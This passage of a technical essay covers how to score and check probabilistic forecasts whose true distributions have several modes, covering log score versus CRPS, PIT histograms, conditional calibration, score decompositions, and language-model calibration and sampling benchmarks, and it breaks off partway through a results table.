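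Most of these changes are modest. With so many models, mean ranks must differ by roughly 8 to pass the benchmark's significance test, and neither of the reversals in the table passes it in both directions. The test is strict because it accounts for comparing every pair. Also, 20 of the 51 entries are variants of Real-TabPFN v2.5 with further training, so a small change in quality can move a model past many near-copies at once.

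The benchmark also reports effect sizes, and those of the leading models are all "negligible". An effect size can be negligible even when scores differ considerably, because it divides the difference between two models' typical scores by the spread of scores across datasets, and much of that spread comes from the datasets' different units. CatBoost, an older method based on decision trees, has a median CRPS 28 per cent higher than the leader's, and this difference also counts as negligible.

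The benchmark doesn't sort its datasets by whether the right forecast has more than one mode, so these results don't show how well the models handle separate modes. Rankings might change more on datasets where the right forecast has more than one.

### Choosing a score

Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, partly because differences in it can be interpreted directly. D's log score is better than B's by 0.60 nats, so the geometric mean of D's density at the outcomes is about 1.8 times B's. If a bookmaker set fair odds according to B and a gambler spread bets according to D, the gambler's wealth would typically grow by the same factor with each outcome. B has the better CRPS, but a bookmaker who chose it for that reason would soon go bankrupt.

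Others choose a score according to the decision the forecast will inform. Landsgesell and colleagues argue that no score is best for every purpose, and suggest versions of the CRPS that give more weight to the tails when errors there are especially harmful. In the theory that Merkle and Steyvers use for yes-or-no events, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions, each with its own cost-loss ratio t. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The log score gives each ratio a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a ratio of 1 per cent counts about 25 times as much as a ratio of 50 per cent. The log score therefore suits users who would act on small chances of great harm.

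The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so it suits a group of users who each care whether the outcome passes a single threshold, if their thresholds and cost-loss ratios are spread evenly. B would serve such a group better than D. The group excludes anyone who cares whether the outcome lands in the gap between the modes, because that question involves two thresholds. Du points out that a developer who knows the actual decision and its costs can grade forecasts by the resulting losses and doesn't need a general-purpose score.

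When a forecast has many users or unknown ones, reporting several scores is safer. Adding the scores together still requires deciding how to weight them. The sum of the log score and the CRPS is strictly proper, but B beats D only if one unit of CRPS counts for more than about 0.87 nats. Reporting many scores also lets developers emphasise whichever one makes their model look best, so the organisers of a comparison should name the main score before anyone submits a forecast.

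Reporting the scores separately can also help diagnose errors. If a forecast scores better than another on CRPS but worse on the log score, as B does against D, it may have the balance between low and high outcomes about right but miss the modes, or it may have given almost no probability to a few outcomes that occurred. Comparing the log scores outcome by outcome can distinguish these explanations. B's worse log score comes mostly from the many outcomes near −3, whereas a forecast that gave almost no probability to a rare outcome would score badly on only a few.

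## Can calibration checks find wrong modes?

Scores are useful for comparing forecasts, but a single score is hard to interpret. Forecast B's expected CRPS is 1.82, which is hard to judge without knowing that the true distribution would get 1.64. Calibration checks don't need a second forecast, because they compare stated probabilities with how often outcomes occur.

### The PIT histogram and interval coverage

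The most common check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome. If a forecast gave a 30 per cent chance to values at or below the one that occurred, the PIT value is 0.30. The tester calculates this value for every case and draws a histogram. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10 per cent quantile, so a tenth of PIT values fall below 0.1. The same holds at every other level, so the histogram is flat. When a system gives only random draws, the tester can use the outcome's rank among the draws instead.

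Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. A central 90 per cent interval runs from the 5 per cent quantile to the 95 per cent quantile, so it contains exactly the outcomes with PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. Gneiting and colleagues point out that coverage can therefore be read off the PIT histogram.

Suppose a forecaster issues B every time and A is true. Outcomes of −3 and 3 have PIT values of 0.16 and 0.84. The bars of a ten-bar histogram of PIT values hold about 2, 39, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 39 and 2 per cent of the outcomes. A single hump in the middle usually means that forecasts are too wide, a U shape that they are too narrow, and a slope that they are biased. B's histogram has two humps with a gap between them, because B gives a lot of probability to values that almost never occur.

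B's central 90 per cent interval is about ±5.0 and contains practically every outcome. A tester who reported only that figure would conclude that B is a little too cautious. The central 50 per cent interval, about ±2.05, contains only 3 per cent of outcomes. Somewhere between these levels the coverage has to be correct by accident, and this happens at 72 per cent. (The single-peaked model that Baattrup and colleagues trained also reached its nominal coverage.)

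Other errors in modes leave different traces.

| Forecast | Truth | Central 50% interval covers | Central 90% interval covers | PIT values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 3% | almost 100% | Piles near 0.16 and 0.84 |
| Only the bell at 3 | A | 25% | 45% | Half at 0, the rest evenly spread |
| D (90:10) | A | 28% | 72% | Half above 0.9 |
| A | Only the bell at 3 | 50% | 90% | None below 0.5 |

The forecast in the last row has an invented mode, yet its central intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level. A central interval treats a PIT value of 0.2 the same as one of 0.8. The outcomes missing from the lower half of the histogram appear at the mirrored positions in the upper half, so the histogram shows the error but the count inside each interval doesn't change.

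*MAHA-z* (2026) reports such diagnostics separately. It uses galaxies' colours to estimate their redshifts, which indicate how far away they are. Some colours fit two quite different distances, so the right forecast can have two peaks. *MAHA-z* reports coverage, a count of forecasts with several peaks, and the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a flat histogram. It treats a gap below 0.02 as excellent and one above 0.05 as a sign not to take the forecasts at face value. B's gap is about 0.24, well above the second threshold.

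### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

A forecaster can also get a flat histogram by making errors that cancel across cases. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warned that unreliable forecasts can produce one. Gneiting and colleagues turned Hamill's example into a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. Each time, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters:

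- The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the true distribution equally with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster passes each task to one of three students at random. One is half a unit too high, one is half a unit too low, and the third has the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

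| Forecaster | 50% interval covers | 90% interval covers | Average width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's three students are all wrong, but their errors nearly cancel when combined: the two biased students together produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1, while the third produces too many near 0.5. In theory, the combined distribution is never more than 0.0032 from flat, which would count as excellent on the scale in *MAHA-z*. Both scores still ranked the ideal forecaster first.

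Errors in mode weights can cancel in the same way. Suppose the cases fall into two equally large groups. In the first, the forecaster issues A, with bells at −3 and 3. In the second, the forecaster issues A moved 10 units to the right, with bells at 7 and 13. Both forecasts weight their bells equally, but the left bell's true chance is 80 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. As a result, 80 per cent of PIT values are below 0.5 in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. The combined histogram is flat, and the forecasts have no overall bias.

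A check that Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration would find this error. It compares the average of the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. Here the average forecast gives each of the four bells 25 per cent, while 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of the outcomes fall in them. In the simulation, the same check detected Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one.

A forecast can pass both checks and still have the wrong modes. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an example with three neighbouring intervals, which could stand for three modes. In the example, three situations are equally common.

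| Forecast weights (left, middle, right) | True weights |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The weights are wrong in every situation, but the PIT histogram is perfectly flat and the average forecast matches the distribution of outcomes.

### Conditional calibration and auto-calibration

Testers can keep errors from cancelling by checking smaller groups of similar cases. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast conditionally calibrated for some feature, such as a quantile or the chance of staying below a threshold, if users can take the forecast's statement of that feature at face value. To check a threshold, the tester collects all cases in which the forecast gave, say, a 62.5 per cent chance of staying below it, and sees whether the outcome was below it in about 62.5 per cent of them. This requires only forecasts and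 outcomes, but there must be enough of them for each stated probability.

In the three-interval example, a calibration check can detect the first forecast's error by using a threshold at the midpoint of the middle interval. The forecast gives a 62.5 per cent chance of an outcome below that threshold, but the true frequency is 55 per cent. A check that uses only the boundaries between intervals does not detect the error.

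Auto-calibration, the strongest notion in their hierarchy, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Checking it directly would expose both the three-interval forecasts and the two-group ones, since the outcomes that follow forecast A in the first group split 80:20 instead of 50:50. But a direct check needs many repetitions of the same forecast. An AI system that produces a slightly different distribution each time gives the tester only one outcome per forecast, so the tester has to group similar forecasts or make further assumptions.

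Even an auto-calibrated forecaster can ignore useful information. The climatological forecaster, for example, issues the same distribution before every eruption of the geyser. Finding this fault requires a record of the inputs as well as the forecasts and outcomes. In *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use such records to train a model that estimates, for any input, how often the PIT value falls below each level. If the estimate differs from the level, the forecast is miscalibrated for that kind of input, and the estimate can be used to reshape it. In their work on galaxy distances, this reshaping recovered separate peaks. The method needs enough calibration data near each input, so it can't show that forecasts are calibrated for inputs unlike any in the data.

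Gneiting and Resin deliberately leave inputs out, following the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that a forecaster's record should consist only of forecasts and outcomes. This approach suits a tester who has no access to what the forecaster knew.

### Highest-density regions

A highest-density region is the smallest set of values that holds a given share of the probability. It contains every value whose density exceeds some cut-off. For forecast A, it has two separate pieces and leaves out the gap between them, which a central interval would include.

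To check calibration with highest-density regions, the tester finds the total probability that the forecast gave to values with a higher density than the outcome. As with the PIT, the results should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. *Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R* (2019) describes software that calculates both. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as versions of one method, in which the tester chooses a numerical summary of the outcome and applies the PIT to it. If the summary is the forecast density at the outcome, the method checks highest-density regions.

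The choice of summary also matters for forecasts of several quantities at once, where two clusters may not show up when each quantity is viewed separately. Laajil and colleagues also propose using the outcome's position along the direction in which the forecast varies most. If that direction runs from one cluster to the other, the two modes become visible.

Highest-density regions are especially good for detecting outcomes that fall in a gap between modes. If the forecast is A but outcomes follow B, A's central 90 per cent interval covers 77 per cent of outcomes, while its 90 per cent highest-density region covers 27 per cent.

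These regions are less reliable for checking mode weights. If outcomes come only from the bell at 3 and the forecast is A, the region's coverage is exactly right at every level, as the central interval's was. A's two bells are equally high, so the check gives the same result whichever bell the outcome came from. *MIRA* (2026), which proposes a different test of predictive distributions, also warns that correct coverage of these regions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

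Unequal weights can also cause a region to leave out a mode. Forecast D gives the bell at 3 a 10 per cent chance, but a region that holds up to about 87 per cent of D's probability leaves that bell out completely. At 90 per cent, the region includes an interval about 0.4 wide around 3. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* notes that with a finite number of samples, a tiny change near such a cut-off can decide whether a mode is included. A user who wants to know about a small but harmful mode should therefore look at its probability directly.

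### Testing the mode weights

Before seeing any outcomes, the tester can divide the number line at the valleys between modes and add up the probability that each forecast gives to each region. This makes each forecast categorical, like a forecast of which of three parties will win an election. Once the outcome is known, the tester can apply the log score to the probability of the region it fell in.

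For the log score, this divides the total loss exactly into two parts:

−ln(density at outcome) = −ln(probability of its region) − ln(density within that region)

The first part scores the weights, and the second scores the shape and position of each mode. With a cut at 0, D's gap of 0.511 nats comes entirely from the weights. When both bells are twice as wide, A loses 0.318 nats, all of it from the shapes.

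The measured error in B's weights depends on where the tester cuts the range of outcomes. A single cut at 0 shows no error, because half of B's probability and half of the outcomes fall on each side. If the tester cuts at −1.5 and 1.5 instead, so that the gap is also a region, B gives the three regions 31, 38 and 31 per cent of its probability, while about 50, 0.1 and 50 per cent of the outcomes fall there. About 0.47 of B's 1.11 nats then counts as an error in weights.

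A simple count can be enough to reject a forecast. If 10 of 20 outcomes come from the bell at 3, the chance of a count that high under D is about 1 in 140,000. When the forecasts differ from case to case, the simplest check compares a region's average forecast probability with how often outcomes fall there. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, call agreement between the two "occurrence calibration". They pair it with a PIT check on only the outcomes in that region, and note that a flat overall PIT histogram doesn't generally guarantee that a forecast passes both checks.

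The three-interval example passes even this pair of checks, because each interval's average forecast probability and its observed frequency are both one-third, and the shapes within the intervals are right. To find the error, the tester has to sort the cases by the probability stated for an interval. When the forecast gives the middle interval 25 per cent, outcomes fall there 10 per cent of the time, and when it gives 50 per cent, they do so 80 per cent of the time.

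Wessel and Allen also use their two conditions to correct forecasts. They recalibrate the shape within each region and then rescale the regions' probabilities to match observed frequencies. On day-ahead electricity prices, this made forecasts of negative prices much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. Standard recalibration methods did not produce reliable forecasts of negative prices. The method doesn't guarantee a flat PIT histogram overall.

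In some problems, the regions can be categories, such as "flawed" and "not flawed" for the chatbot filter, rather than ranges of numbers. If someone later inspects the filter, the tester can grade the stated chance of a flaw against what the inspection found.

### Splitting the CRPS

Calibration checks leave out how informative a forecast is, and an average score combines that with calibration in one number. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, separate the two:

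average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation uses two more sets of forecasts. The reference set gives the overall distribution of outcomes as every forecast. Its average CRPS is the uncertainty, which depends only on the outcomes. The recalibrated set replaces each original forecast with the distribution of outcomes that followed it. Miscalibration is how much this recalibration improves the average CRPS. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated set scores than the reference set.

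If a forecaster always issues B but outcomes follow A, recalibration turns B into A. The CRPS of 1.824 then splits into 0.183 for miscalibration, zero for discrimination and 1.641 for uncertainty.

Now suppose that exactly 900 attacks get through a company's filter if it has the flaw, and exactly 10 if it doesn't. Half the companies use a supplier with the flaw in a quarter of its filters, and the other half use one with the flaw in three-quarters. One forecaster ignores the supplier and gives each count a 50 per cent chance. Another is certain of 10 for the better supplier and 900 for the worse one. A third gives the correct odds for each supplier.

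| Forecaster | Average CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the supplier | 222.5 | 0 | 0 | 222.5 |
| Names one count | 222.5 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 222.5 |
| Gives the correct odds | 166.9 | 0 | 55.6 | 222.5 |

The first two forecasters have the same average score but need different fixes. The first is calibrated and needs better information. The second already has that information but always leaves out a mode, and recalibration would lower its score to the third forecaster's.

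Recalibration can't always restore a missing mode in practice. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) describes a method that reweights a system's own random draws. This method can't restore a mode that the system never draws from. The paper also recommends reporting coverage, interval length, PIT, CRPS and scores for threshold events together, since a good result on one doesn't ensure good results on the others.

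When no forecast repeats in real data, the exact split replaces each forecast with the outcome that occurred. These recalibrated forecasts score perfectly, so the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with a method from *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019). They assume that if one forecast is at least as high as another at every quantile, the same should hold after recalibration.

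For one-day-ahead forecasts of rain at Frankfurt Airport, their method split an average CRPS of 0.75 into 0.34 of miscalibration plus 1.21 of uncertainty, minus 0.80 of discrimination. Recalibration would have removed almost half the loss, at least on the data used to fit it. Three older methods gave a miscalibration of only 0.08 to 0.18, so figures from different methods aren't comparable.

The ordering assumption causes problems for forecasts with several modes. A and B have no order, because A is higher at some quantiles and lower at others. If few pairs of forecasts have an order, the recalibrated forecasts again come close to the outcomes, and the miscalibration looks too large. Arnold and colleagues suggest cutting off the far tails, where many cumulative distributions cross, but those of A and B also cross in the middle. A tester can instead split a score for the mode weights alone.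 With two modes, each forecast then reduces to a single probability, and any two probabilities have an order.

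## What can be graded when the question is yes or no?

Many safety questions have only two answers, such as whether an attacker will get past a chatbot's filter. The predictive distribution for such an event is a single probability, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance is 60 per cent if the filter has a flaw and 1 per cent if it doesn't, and that a flaw is as likely as not. Those average to 30.5 per cent. Another forecaster has seen many similar filters and is confident that the chance is 30.5 per cent. Both submit the same number, so they get the same score whatever happens.

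Averaging two probabilities of one event gives a single number, so it doesn't preserve both modes the way averaging two bell curves did in the coin example.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that someone who maximises expected utility needs only the averaged forecast to choose an action. If the forecasters must decide immediately whether to take a precaution that costs 20 and prevents a harm that would cost 100, both should take it. But suppose an inspection could first show whether the filter has the flaw. The torn forecaster would then take the precaution only if the flaw was present, which cuts their expected loss from 20 to 10.5. The inspection is therefore worth up to 9.5 to the torn forecaster and nothing to the settled one.

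### Why one outcome cannot reveal the spread

An obvious remedy is to ask for the whole distribution over probabilities and score that. Call the reported distribution Q, and let L(Q, yes) and L(Q, no) be its losses under the two outcomes. If m is the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, the expected loss is

m × L(Q, yes) + (1 − m) × L(Q, no)

This formula depends on the forecaster's belief only through m. The torn and settled forecasters both have m = 0.305, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. A strictly proper score would have to make a different report uniquely best for each of them, which is impossible. Asking more questions doesn't help if each has only one outcome.

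Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) address the general problem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They explain that the forecast is a distribution over probabilities, but the tester observes only outcomes. They conclude that any statement about the spread has to rest partly on a prior, meaning an assumption made before seeing the data. They also state a stronger theorem, that a score of this kind cannot be proper under either of two conditions. One of the conditions seems too broad, because the Brier score of m satisfies it and is proper, although it ignores the rest of Q. The argument from the formula above doesn't need the stronger theorem.

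Developers have nevertheless trained models with losses of this kind. They commonly average the losses of probabilities drawn from Q. With the Brier score, this average equals the squared error of m plus the variance of Q, so the torn forecaster loses an extra 0.087 by reporting that it is torn. Many developers add a penalty for departing from a flat distribution, which pushes the other way. The spread the trained model reports then depends on the penalty's weight.

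### Repeated outcomes

A tester can see the spread by observing more than one outcome with the same underlying probability. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a model that looks at X-rays and gives a 50 per cent chance that a bone needs a cast. Every such scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases, but two doctors judging independently would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

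The same works for the filter if two attackers try it independently.

| Result of two attempts | Torn (1% or 60%) | Settled (30.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 18.0% | 9.3% |
| One succeeds | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Neither succeeds | 57.0% | 48.3% |

If half of all filters have the flaw, the settled forecaster's log score is worse by an average of 0.081 nats per pair of attempts. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proves that a model with calibrated forecasts of such pairs also gives calibrated estimates of how much the underlying probabilities vary.

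Pairs of attempts determine the mean and variance of the probabilities, but not their modes. A distribution that is highest at zero and falls across almost the whole range can have the same mean and variance as the torn forecaster's two values, and it then gives the same forecast for every pair. Three attempts would distinguish them slightly, because the chance that all three succeed is 10.8 per cent for the torn forecaster and 12.8 per cent for the other distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k outcomes per case give estimates of the first k moments, and that the remaining error in the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

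Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, can't be repeated. But a developer can often run the same AI model on the same input as many times as they like.

A check that uses single outcomes can seem to test the spread when it doesn't. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, whenever it reports a given distribution over probabilities, the event happens as often as the distribution's mean implies. This can expose errors that ordinary calibration misses, for example if events with a wide reported spread happen more often than events with a narrow one and the same mean. But a forecaster who reports "1 or 60 per cent" for every filter when the true chance is always 30.5 per cent would pass, because the mean is correct even though no filter has a 1 or 60 per cent chance.

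### What the Brier score grades

Although each question has only one outcome, a tester can grade the stated probabilities over many questions. The crudest way is to compare the average forecast with the base rate, the share of events that happened. This check uses only the mean, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual cases can pass it.

Suppose a company releases 100 updates to an AI agent. Five of the 50 minor updates and 25 of the 50 major ones cause an incident, so the base rate is 30 per cent. All four forecasters in the table forecast 30 per cent on average.

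| Forecaster | Minor updates | Major updates | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Well informed | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident | 0% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Backwards | 50% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The Brier score splits into the same three parts as the CRPS. To calculate them, the tester groups the cases by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of "yes" in its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, so the overconfident forecaster, for example, scores 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18.

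The uninformative forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check wouldn't separate them from the well-informed one either. The backwards forecaster gets a perfect score for discrimination because their forecasts separate the safer updates from the riskier ones, but with the labels swapped. The Brier score ranks all four sensibly, but it can't show whether a forecaster who says 30 per cent is torn or settled.

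### How modes return over many runs

Separate modes reappear when one unknown affects many yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a developer will run an agent 100 times. There is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has a flaw that makes each run fail with probability 0.4. Without the flaw, no run fails. Each run has a 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 per cent chance of failing. A second forecaster also gives each run a 2 per cent chance but treats the failures as independent.

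If a tester scores the runs one at a time, both forecasters have submitted 2 per cent a hundred times, so their scores are identical whatever the results, even though their forecasts of the total number of failures are very different.

| Total failures in 100 runs | Shared flaw | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Chance of none | 95.0% | 13.3% |
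| Chance of 1 to 10 | almost 0 | 86.7% |
| Chance of more than 20 | 5.0% | almost 0 |

The shared-flaw forecast has one mode at 0 and another near 40. If it is correct, the expected log score gap has two parts:

- With no failures, the independent forecast loses by ln(0.95/0.133), or 1.97 nats. This happens 95 per cent of the time, so it contributes 1.87.
- With the flaw, there are about 40 failures, and the independent forecast loses by 87.4 nats on average. This happens 5 per cent of the time, so it contributes 4.37.

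The gap is therefore about 6.2 nats per batch of 100 runs. The forecasts also differ in expected CRPS, which is 1.91 failures for the shared-flaw forecast and 3.04 for the independent one.

Even a single clean batch is evidence against independence, since it is about seven times as likely under the shared-flaw forecast as under independence. But it hardly tests the 5 per cent figure, because 100 runs of one agent amount to only one observation of whether the flaw exists. A forecaster who gave the flaw a 1 per cent chance would score only 0.04 nats better on a clean batch.

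The tester also has to group the right runs. If each run came from a different agent, and each agent had its own separate 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the failures would be independent and their total would follow the rival's forecast exactly.

Scoring runs one at a time can work if the forecasters are allowed to update after each result. If the first run fails, the shared-flaw forecaster knows the flaw is there and raises the next forecast to 40 per cent. If the first ten runs are clean instead, they lower it to about 0.013 per cent. The rival always forecasts 2 per cent. The probabilities a forecaster gave to each result in turn multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so the log scores of the updated forecasts add up to the log score of the sequence. The expected gap is again 6.2 nats, because both forecasters consider every ordering of a given number of failures equally likely.

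### The energy score and dependence

A joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. The log score of the combination that occurs is strictly proper, but 100 runs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and a system that supplies only random draws may never draw the one that occurs. Testers often use the energy score instead, usually with β = 1. It has the same form as in one dimension, but the outcome and the draws are now lists of values, compared by straight-line distance. If 1 stands for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the distance between two sets of results is the square root of the number of runs on which they differ. In the shared-flaw example, the true forecast has an expected energy score of 0.31 and the independent forecast has 0.57, so the energy score detects this error easily.

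The energy score reacts much less to subtler mistakes about dependence. In a 2013 study of two normally distributed variables, Pinson and Tastu found that mistaking perfect correlation for none worsened the score by only 7 per cent. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic test in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each dataset. They treated each model in turn as the truth, drew outcomes from it, and scored all eight models against those outcomes.

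On average, the models' energy scores were 1.23 times the true model's. The ratio was 2.79 for the variogram score, which raises the difference between each pair of variables to a power p (0.5 in these results) and compares it with its forecast average. When one of the more complex models was the truth, a wrong model beat it on 39 to 42 per cent of single outcomes under the energy score, and on 31 or 32 per cent under the variogram score. However, the variogram score isn't strictly proper. For instance, it can't detect an error that shifts every variable by the same amount.

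An error that changes a score by only a small percentage isn't necessarily hard to detect, as the comb of spikes showed for the CRPS. Ziel and Berk (2019) make this objection to the 2013 study in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*. They repeated the study with 512 outcomes and measured the difference between forecasts in standard errors. When the true correlation was 0 and the forecast correlation was 0.4 or more, the energy scores of the true and wrong forecasts differed by at least about 4 standard errors. For a difference of 4 standard errors, the formula for 80 per cent power gives a required sample of about 200 outcomes. Alexander and colleagues' results also support the objection. With p = 2, the variogram score had by far the highest ratio, 78, but gave a wrong model the better score on at least half of single outcomes.

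Two hundred outcomes is still a lot for many forecasting tests, and problems with more variables can need more. Marcotte and colleagues tested forecasts that left out weak correlations between many normal variables. With 30 outcomes, the log score detected the omission 80 per cent of the time. When all the variables were equally correlated, the energy score detected it 25 per cent of the time on average, even with the most favourable number of draws. They estimate that the energy score would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did better, at 51 per cent, but it assumes normal distributions. That assumption was correct in this test, but when forecasts were missing a mode, the score detected the error only 7 per cent of the time.

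If dependence between outcomes matters because of one consequence, it is usually better to score that consequence directly. A developer worried about many runs failing together can score forecasts of the total number of failures, which needs only a one-dimensional score.

### Learning the spread from people

For an event that happens only once, information about the spread has to come from a source other than outcomes. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduced in May 2026, gets it from human forecasters. A Beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean it gets narrower as the parameters grow. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so a yes-or-no outcome gives them the same log score, even though their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20.

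The calibrator is a small language model with a billion parameters. It takes a question and a probability that another language model has stated, and returns a mixture of five Beta distributions. Training minimises the log score of the mixture's mean, given the outcome, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a histogram of human forecasts to the mixture.

A simulation shows why the human forecasts are needed. The team generated 30,000 questions of three types, each with a known Beta distribution and one outcome per question. For the most uncertain type, the true distribution was Beta(5, 5). A network trained only on outcomes gave Beta(0.6, 0.8), which has peaks at 0 and 1 instead of one at 0.5. With simulated human forecasts added, the network gave Beta(4.5, 5.0). The test was generous because the simulated people drew their forecasts from the true distribution. The paper's derivation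 shows that the outcome loss depends only on the mean, so more single outcomes wouldn't help, contrary to the paper's suggestion that unlimited outcomes would also reveal the parameters.

The main experiment used 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events. The 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table gives Brier scores for four of the seven language models.

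| Source of initial forecast | As stated | Isotonic regression | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The calibrator beat isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts stated probabilities without changing their order, every time. Adding human forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as the results varied between training runs. The human crowd scored 0.061, but unlike the models, people could follow the news while a question was open.

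The answer to 83 per cent of the test questions was "no", so someone who knew that and always said 17 per cent would have scored 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.141. All four models did worse than this before calibration, although they had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72 per cent of the time, but its overconfidence worsened its score more than this ability improved it.

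These Brier scores grade only the mixture's mean, and the evidence about its shape is weaker. Training on human forecasts brought the mixtures closer to the human histograms. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the average divergence fell from 11.6 to 9.5. But if the team measured this divergence in the same direction as in training, a flat distribution over the histogram's 100 bins would have done better, because its divergence can't exceed ln 100, or about 4.6.

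The team also found that questions with wider predicted distributions had worse Brier scores on average, whereas language models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. The spread could help people decide which forecasts to double-check, but the mean alone might explain the pattern. A calibrated forecast of 50 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a forecast of 5 per cent, whatever the spread. Distributions centred near 50 per cent also have more room to be wide. Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. To show that the calibrator's spread is informative in itself, the team would have to compare questions with the same mean.

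Even a perfect match to the histograms would show only that the calibrator had learned how much people disagree. Forecasters who all read the same misleading report may agree closely and all be wrong. For Polymarket, which supplied about three-quarters of the test questions, the histograms don't even measure disagreement. The site publishes prices instead of individual forecasts, so the team used the range of prices over time. A market that moved from 20 to 80 per cent as news came in would produce a wide histogram even if the traders agreed at every moment.

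## How well do language models state or sample distributions with several modes?

To give a good forecast with two modes, a language model has to identify two separate outcomes as likely and then express that in numbers. Testers can examine the second step alone by telling the model which distribution to use.

### Drawing values from a given distribution

UnpredictaBench, which Abaskohi and colleagues released in June 2026, contains 448 tasks. Most name a distribution, describe a random process in words or show a short random program, and the model has to reply with one possible outcome. Eighty tasks combine two or more distributions, and 318 use one. Another 30 describe real-world processes, such as which of several servers replies first, and 20 require a shuffled list.

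The team gave each task to each model 100 times in separate queries, with reasoning switched off. They compared the 100 answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model fails if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary random number generator passes every task.

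No language model passed 40 per cent of the tasks overall. The table gives pass rates for eight of the twenty models, and the last two columns leave out the real-world and shuffling tasks.

| Model | Announced | All tasks | Combined distributions | Single distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | December 2025 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 33.7% |
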